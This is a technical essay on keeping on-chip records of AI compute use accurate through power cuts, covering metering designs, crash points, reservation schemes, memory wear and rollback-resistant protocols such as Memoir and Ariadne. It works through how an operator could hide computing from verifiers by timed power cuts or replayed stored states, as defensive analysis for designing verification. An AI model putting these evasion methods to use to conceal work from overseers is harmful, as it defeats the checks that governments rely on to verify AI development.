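# Power cuts and crash consistency in on-chip records of AI compute use

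## Usage records on AI chips and what a power cut can do to them

A usage record is a chip's stored account of the computing it has done, kept as a running total, a log of entries, or both. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put such a record on the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so that an outside party could later check how much computing took place. The operator runs the chip, and the verifier reads the record and judges whether it is complete. Crash consistency, an idea from databases and file systems, means that stored data still makes sense after a machine stops without warning. It matters here because the operator also controls the chip's electricity supply, and a chip that loses power halfway through updating its record may restart with work missing from the record or counted twice.

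### Why meter compute on the chip

Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: training runs need large installations that draw a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already relies on such a count. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training), and it places extra duties on the developer. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical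 means of checking them.

Newer proposals depend on the same kind of bookkeeping. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log each workload and its GPU-hours in a database, so that outsiders could see how much compute goes into making models more capable. They do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, which would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%. In that scheme the company under scrutiny keeps the logs, whereas a meter on the chip would take the first measurement in hardware that the company, ideally, cannot edit.

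*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure, which it calls compute accounting. A meter counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurement begins. The chip then signs its measurements with the private key, so the verifier can confirm which device they came from. The paper also notes that chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, whereas here the users themselves may be the attackers.

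Recent policy interest in the United States has centred on where chips are rather than how they are used. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that policymakers increasingly favour location verification as a way to detect smuggling. However, location checks would not reveal undeclared work done on a chip in its declared location.

### Three architectures

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The published designs use three architectures, and a power cut affects each differently.

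**Many small security blocks.** In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple function the chip needs, such as routing data packets. Each block holds a usage allowance that rises when the block receives a valid licence (a signed permission from a regulator or other authoriser) and falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its function. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, although Ansari notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary.

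In this design, the allowance starts at zero at every power-on, so after a power cut the operator loses whatever remained of the last licence and has to obtain a new one. The allowance does not record past use, however. The authoriser can add up the licences it has issued to find the most work the chip could have done, but it does not know how much of each licence the operator used.

**One enclosed guarantee processor.** In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) put the metering in a separate auxiliary processor, inside an enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the chip in response to it. For stronger guarantees, they propose that this processor also control a component on the path by which data enter and leave the AI chip. Ansari considers this design easier to harden physically, but it creates a single point of failure,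 and nobody has yet published how much it would reduce performance.

Petrie and Aarne work through an example that counts the FLOPs behind a given output. Each chip first goes through a power cycle, which wipes its memory. The guarantee hardware then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero. All data the chip sends to other chips include a list of every session that could have contributed to them, along with each session's count. The receiving hardware adds any session missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any session already there.

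In this scheme, a power cut destroys the count since the last transmission, along with any results still on the chip. Results that had already left the chip were sent with their count, so the operator gains little from the cut. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that work towards messages the chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating training material, may go uncounted. The scheme suits a verifier who wants to know how much computing went into a particular model, but it is not enough to measure a chip's total use over a month, because every restart opens a new session at zero.

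**Adapted performance counters.** The cheapest option would reuse counters that chips already have. The H100 counts FLOPs, instructions and memory accesses, among other things. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined adversary because chip designers intended the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device). Ansari would use adapted counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification.

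### What current chips keep

Current commercial GPUs hold no usage record that a verifier could trust. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that a privileged host (the controlling computer, with full administrative rights) can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. Instead of relying on stored records, they set the GPU timed computing puzzles and infer from the speed of its answers how busy it is with other work. This leaves no stored total for a power cut to erase, but it gives only a statistical indication of activity.

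These chips already keep ordinary maintenance statistics, including some that survive a loss of power and can last for the life of the device. NVIDIA distinguishes two kinds of memory-error count in the manual for its management tool, nvidia-smi. Volatile counts restart whenever the driver (the host software that operates the GPU) loads. Aggregate counts persist indefinitely, and on chips from the Ampere generation onwards the tool no longer lets an administrator clear them. The GPU also has a small persistent store, the InfoROM, which receives "black box" data that include a cumulative running time.

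The statistics closest to a usage record are less durable. Energy consumption would be a natural proxy for computing done, but the total returned by NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* covers only the period since the last driver reload. An optional accounting mode stores statistics on each GPU process in a circular buffer, where new entries overwrite the oldest, and an administrator can clear the buffer with one command. This mode reports a process's execution time as zero until the process ends, so a crash in the middle of a long job happens before the actual time is available.

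### The parts of a usage record

Volatile memory is fast but loses its contents without power. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents, but it is usually slow to write and wears out after a limited number of writes. A practical meter would therefore count in volatile memory and periodically copy the result to non-volatile memory. A power cut can erase whatever the meter has counted since the last copy.

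Even if the total is stored durably, an operator with access to the storage could save a copy of its contents and restore it later, which is called a rollback. A signature does not prevent this, because the old copy's signature is also genuine. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, encountered this problem in an earlier licensing design, where the chip has to remember which licences it has already used. Petrie's preferred remedy was a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only increase. If the counter is higher than the stored data imply, the data are out of date.

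Such counters can have few bits. Petrie proposed building one from spare eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can change once and never restore, and guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. That might be enough to record occasional licences, but the bits would soon run out if every minute of work used one. A variant of the later security-block design uses antifuses, another write-once memory, and Petrie estimates that it would need 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from a source outside the block, which Petrie notes an attacker might be able to disable.

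A log breaks the total down by period. A typical entry would hold a sequence number, the period it covers, the amount of computing in that period, and an authentication code. The chip computes this code, a short value, from the rest of the entry and a secret key. Without the key, an operator who alters the entry cannot produce a matching code. The verifier checks the code on every entry, looks for missing or repeated sequence numbers, and compares the last entry with the monotonic counter.

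### Why control of the power matters

These protections apply only to data that the chip has already written. A signature on a total of 500 units proves that the chip reported that total, but not that it did no further work before its power failed. An entry that never reached non-volatile memory has no authentication code to check, and a counter that never moved looks the same as an idle chip's counter. The operator can therefore hide work by stopping the chip at a suitable moment, without breaking a cipher or extracting a key.

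Cutting power is also cheaper than physical tampering. Petrie prioritises defences against attacks that an operator could apply at low cost to thousands of chips, and regards attacks that need expensive equipment or delicate hardware changes as much less of a threat. Switching off a server is clearly a low-cost attack. It can also have an innocent explanation, because data centres lose power and operators restart faulty machines. O'Gara and colleagues mention in their discussion of licensing that powering off a chip could enable tampering, but they do not develop the point.

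Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery to keep the enclosure's tamper sensors working when someone disconnects the external supply. That battery would not by itself let the meter finish writing its last entry. The designer would also have to provide hold-up energy, a reserve large enough for the write and wired to the meter and its memory.

### The four crash points

If a chip's monotonic counter stands at 500 and its log ends with entry 500, then after another interval of work the chip must raise the counter to 501 and add entry 501 to the log. The crash point is the step at which the chip loses power.

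| Crash point | State after restart | Damage to the usage record |
|---|---|---|
| After the work, before any record | Counter 500, last entry 500 | Erased entry: the interval's work has left no trace |
| After the counter, before the log | Counter 501, last entry 500 | Gap: the counter has moved, but entry 501 does not exist |
| After the log, before the counter | Counter 500, last entry 501 | Duplicate: the chip may use number 501 again or count the interval twice |
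| During a write | Counter or entry partly old and partly new | Torn write: the value is unreadable or wrong |

An erased entry is the most useful outcome for an operator who wants to hide work, because the counter and the log agree and every authentication code is valid. If the entries carry times, the verifier may notice a gap, but a chip that was off would leave the same gap.

Because the counter here only numbers the entries, the verifier can tell that one entry is missing but not how much work it described. If the counter instead held the total amount of computing, the verifier would still know the amount and would lose only the detail.

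The duplicate appears after the restart, when the chip reads 500 from its counter and gives the next interval the number 501, which the log already contains. Two different entries then have the same number, and both have valid codes. Recovery software may instead repeat the unfinished update and charge the operator a second time for the same work.

If a torn write damages a log entry, the authentication code will reveal the damage but cannot restore the entry's contents. Damage to the counter is more serious because the verifier relies on the counter to detect a rollback.

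The verifier can infer from a gap, a duplicate or a torn write that something interrupted the chip, but accidental and deliberate power cuts leave the same traces. The kinds of damage that are possible depend on whether the chip records work before or after doing it. Some protocols link the counter and the log closely enough that the chip can repair a mismatch between them when it restarts.

An operator can also reach these crash points without cutting the power. The nvidia-smi tool has a reset command that clears a GPU's hardware and software state, and NVIDIA advises power cycling the whole machine if the GPU is still unhealthy afterwards. Reloading the driver restarts the volatile error counts and the energy total. On Linux, the driver unloads whenever no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has set it to stay loaded, so those counts can restart with each new computing job.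 A meter whose working total depends on the driver would have the same problem. A separate guarantee processor could in principle keep counting through a driver reload, provided that the operator's reset command does not also reset it.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips. Each chip writes a usage record every 60 seconds and takes five minutes to restart after a crash. It keeps its record in non-volatile memory that can withstand 100,000 writes. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular product. More frequent records would leave less work unrecorded if a chip crashed, but would wear out the memory sooner. A slow restart increases the computing time the operator loses in every crash, whether or not the operator intended the crash.

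## What follows from recording before or after the work

A chip computes in arithmetic units and keeps its usage record in a separate memory. The record for each interval of work becomes permanent at a single instant. If that happens before the work ends, a power cut between the two leaves a record of work the chip never finished. If it happens after the work begins, a power cut between the two leaves work unrecorded. Because work takes time, at least one of these gaps always exists. Shorter intervals make the gap smaller, but faster memory and stronger cryptography cannot eliminate it.

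The designer can still choose whether a crash risks an undercount or an overcount. If the chip records each interval only after completing it, a crash can cause an undercount but never an overcount. Recording the interval before starting it reverses this. Recording halfway through allows both errors, and the verifier would not know which one a particular crash had caused.

### Why a database can undo and a chip cannot

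Databases have a similar problem and appear to avoid it. To move money between two accounts, a database must change two balances, and a crash after the first change would make the money disappear. The usual solution is write-ahead logging, which Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, credits to the database researcher Jim Gray. The database writes the old and new balances to a log in storage that survives a crash before it overwrites the balances. To complete the transfer, it adds a "commit" record to the log.

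After a crash, a recovery program reads the log. If it finds the commit record, it redoes any change that had not yet reached the stored balances. If the commit record is missing, it restores the old balances. The recovery program can also crash, so *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) required that repeating a step do no harm. Stored items carry version numbers, and the program skips any step whose result is already in place.

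The commit record is a single write, and the transfer has happened only once that write is complete, whatever state the balances are in. This works because the balances are data, which the database can overwrite as often as necessary.

Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it. He gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples of devices that perform real actions, and in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's he added the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal. A database should hold back a real action until the commit record is safe. If the action later proves to be a mistake, the only remedy is compensation, a further action that makes up for it.

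Computing on an AI chip is a real action in Gray's sense, one that cannot be undone. The chip has used the electricity, and the operator may already have copied the results to another machine. Restoring the old counter value would only remove the evidence. If a meter used a database's recovery procedure unchanged, the operator could therefore hide work by computing for most of an interval, cutting the power before the meter writes the commit record, and letting the recovery program delete the unfinished entry.

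A meter can still use the first half of the method. In write-ahead recording, the chip stores the record durably before it allows the work to start. After a crash, the chip counts every stored entry as work done and never undoes one.

Gray also numbered deferred actions so that a restarted system would not carry out the same one twice. This helps when the device that carries them out can report which numbers it has handled. A cash dispenser, for example, could keep its own tally of the notes it has paid out. On a chip, the usage record is the only such tally, so after a crash the meter has no independent count to compare it with.

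### How much an operator can hide when the chip records afterwards

Let T be the time between records and R the time from a power cut until the chip is working again. An operator who wants to hide as much as possible lets the chip work for almost T, cuts the power just before the next record, waits for the restart, and repeats. Each cycle lasts T + R and contains at most T of unrecorded work. No other pattern of cuts does better, because a stretch of unrecorded work cannot last longer than T and has to end in a cut that costs R. The share of the chip's capacity that can go unrecorded is therefore at most

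T / (T + R).

With a record every 60 seconds and a five-minute restart, the limit is 60/360, or 17%. With an hourly record and the same restart time, the limit is 3,600/3,900, or 92%.

For the illustrative operator with 10,000 chips, 17% is the full-time output of about 1,670 chips. To hide that much computing, the operator would have to restart every chip 240 times a day and give up the other 83% of the fleet's capacity. Each hidden hour of computing requires five hours of downtime. With hourly records, it requires only five minutes, which an operator might well accept.

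The formula gives the worst case, in which the operator uses the chip only for hidden work. An operator who hides less needs fewer crashes. Each power cut hides at most T, the time between records, so three cuts a year on one chip hide at most three minutes of work with 60-second records and three hours with hourly records.

The formula also depends on several conditions:

- R has to be the fastest restart the operator can achieve, which may be much shorter than the usual one. If the operator cut it from five minutes to one, the limit for 60-second records would rise from 17% to 50%.
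- T has to be the longest gap between records. A chip that records at unpredictable moments will usually lose less than T, because the operator cannot wait until the last second.
- The operator must have no way to delay or block the write.

The formula includes all computing, whether or not the operator can use the results. A training job holds its progress in the chip's volatile memory, so the operator has to copy that state elsewhere before each cut and load it back afterwards. If saving and loading take c seconds of each interval, the useful hidden share falls to (T − c)/(T + R). When c is 30 seconds, the share falls from 17% to 8% for 60-second records, but only from 92.3% to 91.5% for hourly ones. If saving and loading take a minute, 60-second records leave no useful work to hide. Jobs of many short, independent tasks have less progress to save, although the chip still has to reload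 the model.

A meter that controls the chip's outgoing data could hold back results until it has recorded the work that produced them. A power cut would then destroy the unrecorded results too. The total would still be too low, but the operator could not use the results of the missing work. Petrie and Aarne's scheme, which attaches a count to everything the chip sends, has a similar effect. Waiting for a durable record delays each release and requires one write to non-volatile memory every time.

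Ordinary devices already record some events after they happen, with the same weakness. The Zephyr Project's operating system for small devices includes software for Bluetooth Mesh, a kind of radio network. Each device keeps a list that it uses to reject old messages if someone resends them. By default, it saves changes to the list after five seconds. Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_BT_MESH_RPL_STORE_TIMEOUT* warns that a power loss before the save exposes the device to replayed messages, and that any delay above zero may be a vulnerability where security matters and power can fail suddenly.

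### Reserving use in advance

Storing a separate record before every operation would slow the chip severely. With reservation, the chip instead records a block of future use in one write. Suppose its counter stands at 500 hours. It writes 501, waits until the write is durable, and then works for up to an hour before reserving the next one. If the power fails after 20 minutes, the chip restarts with its counter at 501 and no record of how much of that hour it used. It has to reserve a new hour, and the operator loses the 40 minutes left in the old one.

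The same Bluetooth software uses this method for the numbers on outgoing messages, which must never repeat. According to the Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_BT_MESH_SEQ_STORE_RATE*, a device by default stores its current number only once every 128 messages. When it restarts, it adds 128 to the last stored number, so it begins above any number it could have used. Hedberg explained in *Bluetooth*, the note to the code change that introduced the setting, that the number is stored less often to reduce wear on the flash memory.

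PostgreSQL, a widely used database, gives applications unique numbers from blocks that it logs in advance. Its source code sets the block size at 32, and a crash can make the database skip as many numbers as it had logged ahead. In the mailing-list discussion of *Bug #613*, a developer explained that after a crash the database cannot determine how many of the 32 it had handed out, so it moves ahead by the full 32.

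The bug arose because PostgreSQL stored the sequence's current value during a checkpoint, a routine save of the database's state. Later numbers from the same reserved block changed only the copy in volatile memory, so after a crash the sequence fell back to the saved value and could hand out those numbers again. A meter could fail in the same way if any routine saved the use so far instead of the end of the reserved block.

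Abrahao (2020), in *SEQUENCE values (duplicated) in some corner cases when crash happens*, crashed PostgreSQL on purpose and got the same number twice, because the database had handed out the number before the log entry reserving it reached durable storage. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that this was intentional, since the database protects numbers that applications store in its tables and protecting the rest would slow it down considerably. A copy of the PostgreSQL manual, begriffs open source's *functions-sequence.txt*, advises committing the reservation before putting a number to lasting use outside the database. All of a chip's computing happens outside the meter's records, so the meter must always commit its reservation before the computing starts.

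Reservation, which records a block of chip time before the work begins, overcounts an honest operator's use whenever a chip stops uncleanly, because the unused part of the block stays on the record. With one-hour blocks and three such shutdowns per chip per year (an illustrative figure, not a measured crash rate), the overcount is at most three hours out of 8,760, or 0.034%. If crashes come at random moments within a block, the average overcount is half an hour per crash, or about 0.017% of the year. For 10,000 chips, the maximum is 30,000 chip-hours out of 87.6 million. Power cuts hide no work, because the chip works only inside blocks it has already recorded.

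Three accidental crashes could make hourly recording afterwards undercount use by as much as reservation could overcount it. If the operator adds more crashes, each one can hide up to another hour of use under recording afterwards, whereas under reservation it can add up to another hour to the operator's recorded use.

This protection works only if the verifier counts forfeited blocks as used. An operator might ask for a refund, saying the chip crashed a minute into the hour. If the verifier agrees without independent evidence, the operator can run 59 minutes of secret work, cut the power and get the hour refunded. Reservation with automatic refunds therefore has the same 92% exposure as recording each hour after the work.

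In a clean shutdown, unlike a power cut, the chip can measure how much of its reserved block is unused. It should stop all work, then store a signed entry for the unused part, and do no more work until it has reserved a new block. If it wrote this refund while still computing, the operator could keep using time that the record had already returned. Because the monotonic counter cannot go down, the refund has to be a log entry that the verifier subtracts from the total.

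### Memory wear sets the block size

A memory location that withstands 100,000 writes lasts 69 days at one write a minute and 11.4 years at one write an hour. The table compares different intervals between writes, still assuming the five-minute restart and three accidental crashes a year.

| Time between writes | Recording afterwards: most capacity an operator could hide | Reservation: largest overcount from honest crashes | Time to reach 100,000 writes |
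|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17% | 0.0006% | 69 days |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 0.006% | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.034% | 11.4 years |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0.82% | 274 years |

A chip that has to last five years can write to its memory only once every 26 minutes. Recording after the work at that rate would let an operator hide up to 84% of its capacity. Keeping this below 1% would require recording about every three seconds, which would use up the memory in three and a half days. Reserving compute in advance avoids this conflict, since even one-hour blocks keep the overcount for honest operators very small.

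Memories vary widely in how many writes they can take before wearing out. Jeremy Herbert, a device developer, gave typical figures in *Failure mode of protected storage with faulty NV counters?*, a mailing-list exchange with Zhang (2022) about security firmware for small Arm processors. He put the flash memory in one maker's microcontrollers at 10,000 writes, another maker's on-chip EEPROM (a memory that the chip can rewrite in small units) at about 100,000, and some secure contactless tags at more than a million. A memory limited to 10,000 writes would last about 14 months if it were written once an hour.

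Herbert also pointed out that flash wears by the page, so writing to one counter also wears out the others on its page. A large external memory for the log does not help if the counter that protects it stays in the small internal memory, because the whole record then lasts only as long as the counter.

Worn-out memory can also fail without warning. The firmware relied on the flash driver to report errors and did not read the counter back to see whether it had changed. A counter that stops changing can no longer detect a rollback. Zhang agreed that the firmware should check each write and pointed to a patch that added the check. A meter should also check each write, and should not run if the stored value is wrong. If it kept computing with a stuck counter, someone could disable the record by wearing out the memory.

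Reservation lets the operator wear out the flash, because every restart causes a new write. Zhang noted that the firmware's boot loader, the program that starts the device, already wrote to a counter at each start and could wear out the flash too. With a five-minute restart, an operator who continuously cycled the power would reach 100,000 writes in 347 days. If the meter started within a second of power-on and reserved a block immediately, the same number of writes would take 28 hours. The chip can avoid this faster attack by reserving a block only when there is work to do.

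Wear levelling is the standard remedy. The chip spreads its writes over several locations and takes the highest valid value as the current one. With 16 locations, the 347 days become about 15 years. On flash, each location may need its own page of one to four kilobytes, which Herbert thought was a lot of space for a counter. He preferred a few bits of a more durable memory such as ferroelectric RAM (FRAM), or a separate security chip with a high-endurance counter.

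Larger blocks also need fewer writes, which leaves more room for restarts. One-hour blocks use 43,800 writes in five years of continuous work, leaving room for about 30 restarts a day. Two-hour blocks leave room for about 43. Larger blocks also make rapid power cycling easier to spot. An operator who restarts a chip every five minutes and triggers a one-hour reservation each time adds 12 hours of recorded use for every hour of real time. No working chip could have done that much, so the verifier would see that most of the total came from forfeited blocks.

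### An allowance that disappears with the power

Petrie's security blocks avoid most of the wear by keeping the allowance in volatile memory. A power cut resets the allowance to zero, so the operator loses permission to compute.

This is also reservation, but the durable record is kept off the chip. The licence is the reserved block, and the issuer can write it into its own database before sending it to the chip. That database can take far more writes than a few cells on a chip, and the chip's operator does not control the database's power supply.

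The scheme works only if the operator cannot reuse an old licence after a restart. In the main design, each security block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a licence made for that number. After a power cut, the block generates a new number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

The effect of a reset to zero also depends on whether the counter counts up or down. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a cap on FLOPs that halts the chip once it has performed a set number. If such a cap counted up in volatile memory, a power cut would return the count to zero and give the operator the full quota again, so a cap on total use needs a record of past use that survives power cuts. Petrie's allowance counts down and needs only the remaining balance, so a reset to zero leaves the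 operator with nothing.

Honest operators lose permission and working time because of this protection. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days so that chips can keep working if the connection to the issuer fails, but longer licences also mean larger losses after a crash. With daily licences and three crashes per chip a year, an operator forfeits up to three days of permission per chip each year. The fleet of 10,000 chips would need about 80 replacement licences a day, and each affected chip would stand idle until its licence arrived. That could take some time if the same event, such as a power failure across the site, caused both the crash and the network failure.

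Some of Petrie's alternative designs do use up permanent memory, so restarts matter again. The variant without a random number generator writes one antifuse bit per licence. Its 2,000 bits cover 1,826 daily licences over five years and leave 174 for replacements after restarts, or about 35 a year. A block that runs out of bits must stop, because a counter that cannot advance would repeat its number and make the last licence valid again.

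Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals up to 50 of them. Petrie allows for roughly 100 licences over five years, assuming that licences are monthly and operators do not reset the chips often. Normal use takes 60 of these, which leaves about 40 for restarts, or about eight a year. Each restart beyond that exposes more of the secret and makes a forged licence easier to guess.

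None of these designs records the use it limits. Even the antifuse counter shows only how many licences the chip has accepted, so any history has to come from the issuer's records, which give an upper limit on past use.

The verifier therefore has to trust the issuer's bookkeeping. That may be acceptable when a national regulator issues the licences and checks the results itself. Under a treaty, the other governments would probably want their own copies of the licence records, or a requirement that several parties approve each licence. Petrie mentions, as future work, a tamper-resistant log kept by the security blocks. If that log had to survive a power cut, the designer would again have to choose between recording before and after the work.

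### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The overcount from reservation grows in proportion to the number of crashes. With one-hour blocks it would reach 1% at about 88 unclean shutdowns a year, so the estimate of three a year could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the choice of method. Recording afterwards is much more sensitive to its inputs, because the operator can influence both the restart time and the number of crashes.

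Neither calculation can show that a particular chip follows the required order. Only tests on the hardware can rule out the possibility that the memory controller reports a write as complete while the data are still in a volatile buffer. In that case, the chip would start work while a power cut could still erase the reservation.

The calculations also treat the usage record as one value that changes in a single step. A reservation stored as one number comes close to this. A record with both a counter and a log needs at least two writes, and the power can fail between them even if the chip is designed to make both before starting any work.

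## Protocols that keep a counter and a log in step

A meter that keeps both a counter and a log has to bring them back into step if the power fails between the two writes. Researchers studied this problem well before the proposals to meter AI chips. It affects every trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the machine's owner but stores the program's data on the owner's disk. Such programs need state continuity, which means that after a crash they should always be able to resume from their latest state. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) divides this into three guarantees: an attacker cannot pass off an old state as current; once the program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or does not advance at all; and a power loss never leaves the program unable to resume.

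Commercial processors still do not provide state continuity. *Chimera* (2026) describes rollback as an unsolved weakness of trusted execution environments in general. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) write in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines, the most common form in cloud data centres, have no local counter that could reveal a rollback.

### Why neither simple order works

The simplest design gives each stored state a number. After a restart, the device accepts a state only if its authentication code is valid and its number equals the counter.

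*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) shows why a counter alone is not enough. Suppose the counter and the latest state are both at 7, and the device advances the counter before it stores the new state. If the power fails after the counter reaches 8 but before state 8 reaches the disk, the newest surviving state is number 7. The device has to reject that state, because a rolled-back state would look the same, so the device can never continue.

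On a large fleet this would happen by accident. In tests by Parno and colleagues, a disk write took 43 milliseconds. If every update had a gap that long, and each chip made one record a minute and crashed accidentally three times a year, the illustrative operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 20 chips a year. With hourly records, it would lose about one every three years. Someone would need the authority to reset a locked meter, and an operator with something to hide would have good reason to misuse the reset procedure.

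Storing the state before incrementing the counter avoids the lockout. If the power fails between the writes, state 7 still matches the counter and the device restarts normally. But state 8 is also on the disk with a valid authentication code, and the operator can keep it for later.

For example, suppose state 7 records a total of 100 hours. The operator asks for a one-hour block, and the chip stores a state 8 with a total of 101. The operator cuts the power before the counter moves, restarts from state 7, and asks for an eight-hour block. The chip stores a different state 8, with a total of 108, moves the counter to 8, and computes for eight hours. The operator then cuts the power again and restarts with the earlier state 8. Its number matches the counter, so the chip accepts the total of 101, which leaves out seven hours of work.

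Published designs often describe only how to compare the counter with the log. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), for example, treats any mismatch as a rollback attempt. An accidental crash between the two writes can also cause a mismatch, so the order of the writes and the recovery procedure matter as much as the check.

### Memoir's summary of past requests

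Parno and colleagues changed what the protected memory holds. Instead of counting requests, their system, Memoir, stores a short summary of every request the program has received, in order. It starts at zero, and each new request r updates it:

H(n) = Hash(H(n−1) ‖ r(n)).

The symbol ‖ means that the system joins the two values. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a different sequence of requests that gives the same result. Each request then goes through four steps:

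1. The operator's software saves the latest state and the new request to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the state is authentic and carries the summary now in protected memory.
3. The program adds the new request to the summary and writes the result to protected memory.
4. The program carries out the request and returns the answer with a new state, which the operator's software saves.

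If the power fails after step 3, the protected memory holds the new summary but the disk may hold only the old state and the request. On restart, the program hashes the old summary together with the request. If the result matches the summary in protected memory, the request must be the one the program had already accepted, and the program carries it out again. A different request would give a different hash, so the operator cannot use the crash to change the input.

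Repeating a request is safe only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always give the same answer. The operator then learns nothing from the second run that the first would not have revealed. Memoir therefore draws its random numbers from a generator whose internal state is part of the saved state, and it treats the time of day as an input.

The program has to update the summary before it acts. Parno and colleagues give the example of a password checker that takes longer to reject a wrong password than to accept a right one. An operator who saw no quick answer could conclude that the guess was wrong and cut the power. If the summary had not changed, the checker would restart with no trace of the guess. They rejected two-phase commit, a standard database method, for a similar reason. In the version they considered, the program would first return an encrypted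 provisional result, and the operator could study its size or timing before deciding whether to make it final.

On a desktop computer with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common security chip, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request. Writing the request to disk took 43 milliseconds, and writing the summary to the TPM's non-volatile memory took the other 33. This delay would hardly matter to a meter that reserves an hour at a time, although the memory would still wear out.

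#### The variant that needs a backup supply

A second version, Memoir-Opt, avoids most of the wear by keeping the running summary in a volatile TPM register. Software can change this register only by hashing another value into it, and a reboot sets it to zero. Before a shutdown, a routine condenses the summary into non-volatile memory. Memoir-Opt makes two non-volatile writes per start, so a memory that withstands 100,000 writes lasts for 50,000 starts, or about 136 years at one a day. Memoir-Opt also saves 17 milliseconds per request.

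The shutdown routine needs warning before the power fails, so Memoir-Opt requires an uninterruptible power supply. An operator could disconnect that supply and let the register go blank. To prevent a rollback, the program sets a guard bit in non-volatile memory while the register is in use, and the shutdown routine clears it. If the program starts with the guard bit set and the register at zero, it does not run. Each update also mixes a secret value into the register, which stops the operator from rebuilding an old summary by resubmitting old requests.

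These measures protect the record but can cause a permanent lockout. If a usage meter relied on them, a failed battery in an honest operator's data centre would have the same effect as sabotage. The design would suit a meter better if its hold-up energy were stored inside the tamper-resistant enclosure, and Parno and colleagues suggested adding a capacitor to the TPM.

#### The machine-checked proof

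Parno and colleagues used TLA+, a language for describing a system as a sequence of states, to prove both versions safe. The proofs contain 243 definitions, 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps, and a program checked them all.

Memoir's correctness proof starts from an ideal specification in which the program always continues from its most recent output. A more detailed specification describes Memoir's disk, volatile memory and protected memory, and lists the actions that can change them. These include a restart, which clears the volatile memory, and an attacker filling that memory with almost any values. The proof shows that every possible sequence of these actions matches a sequence that the ideal specification allows. It covers safety, meaning that the program never runs from a wrong state. An informal argument about the design supports the claim that the program can always continue after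 a crash.

### Ariadne: store, then increment

Ariadne returns to a plain counter and repairs the state-first order. To accept a new input when the counter stands at 7, the program takes three steps:

1. It stores the new state, including the input, with the number 8.
2. It moves the counter from 7 to 8.
3. It acts on the input.

Recovery takes longer. The program reads the counter and accepts only a state with that number. It stores the same state under the next number and increments the counter to match, then repeats both steps. It resumes only after the second increment.

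| Where the power fails | Counter | Which state the program accepts | Result of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before state 8 is on the disk | 7 | State 7 | Old state continues as number 9; the new input never took effect |
| After storing state 8, before the increment | 7 | State 7, because 8 is ahead of the counter | Old state continues as number 9; the leftover state 8 is now too old |
| After the increment, before acting | 8 | State 8 | New state continues as number 10, and the program acts on the input |
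| After acting | 8 | State 8 | Same as above; a deterministic program gives the same answer again |
| During recovery from state 7, after one increment | 8 | Either the leftover state 8 or the recovered copy | Whichever the operator supplies continues as number 10 |

The last row is safe even though two different states match the counter, because the program has not yet acted on either and must complete two more increments before it does.

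#### Why one increment is not enough

Consider a password checker with one guess left, recorded in state 7. Suppose that its recovery procedure used only one increment.

The operator submits the guess "red". The checker stores state 8, which records that no guesses remain and "red" is waiting, but the operator cuts the power before the counter moves. On restart, the checker recovers from state 7, stores it again as state 8, and moves the counter to 8. Two stored states now match the counter: the recovered one, with a guess left, and the leftover one, with "red" waiting.

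The checker resumes from the recovered state, and the operator submits "blue". The checker stores this as state 9, and the operator cuts the power again before the increment. The operator then restarts with the leftover "red" state. Recovery copies that state to number 9, moves the counter to 9, and checks "red". If that guess is wrong, the operator cuts the power once more and supplies the other state 9, which contains "blue" and also matches the counter. The checker has then tested two guesses when it should have allowed one.

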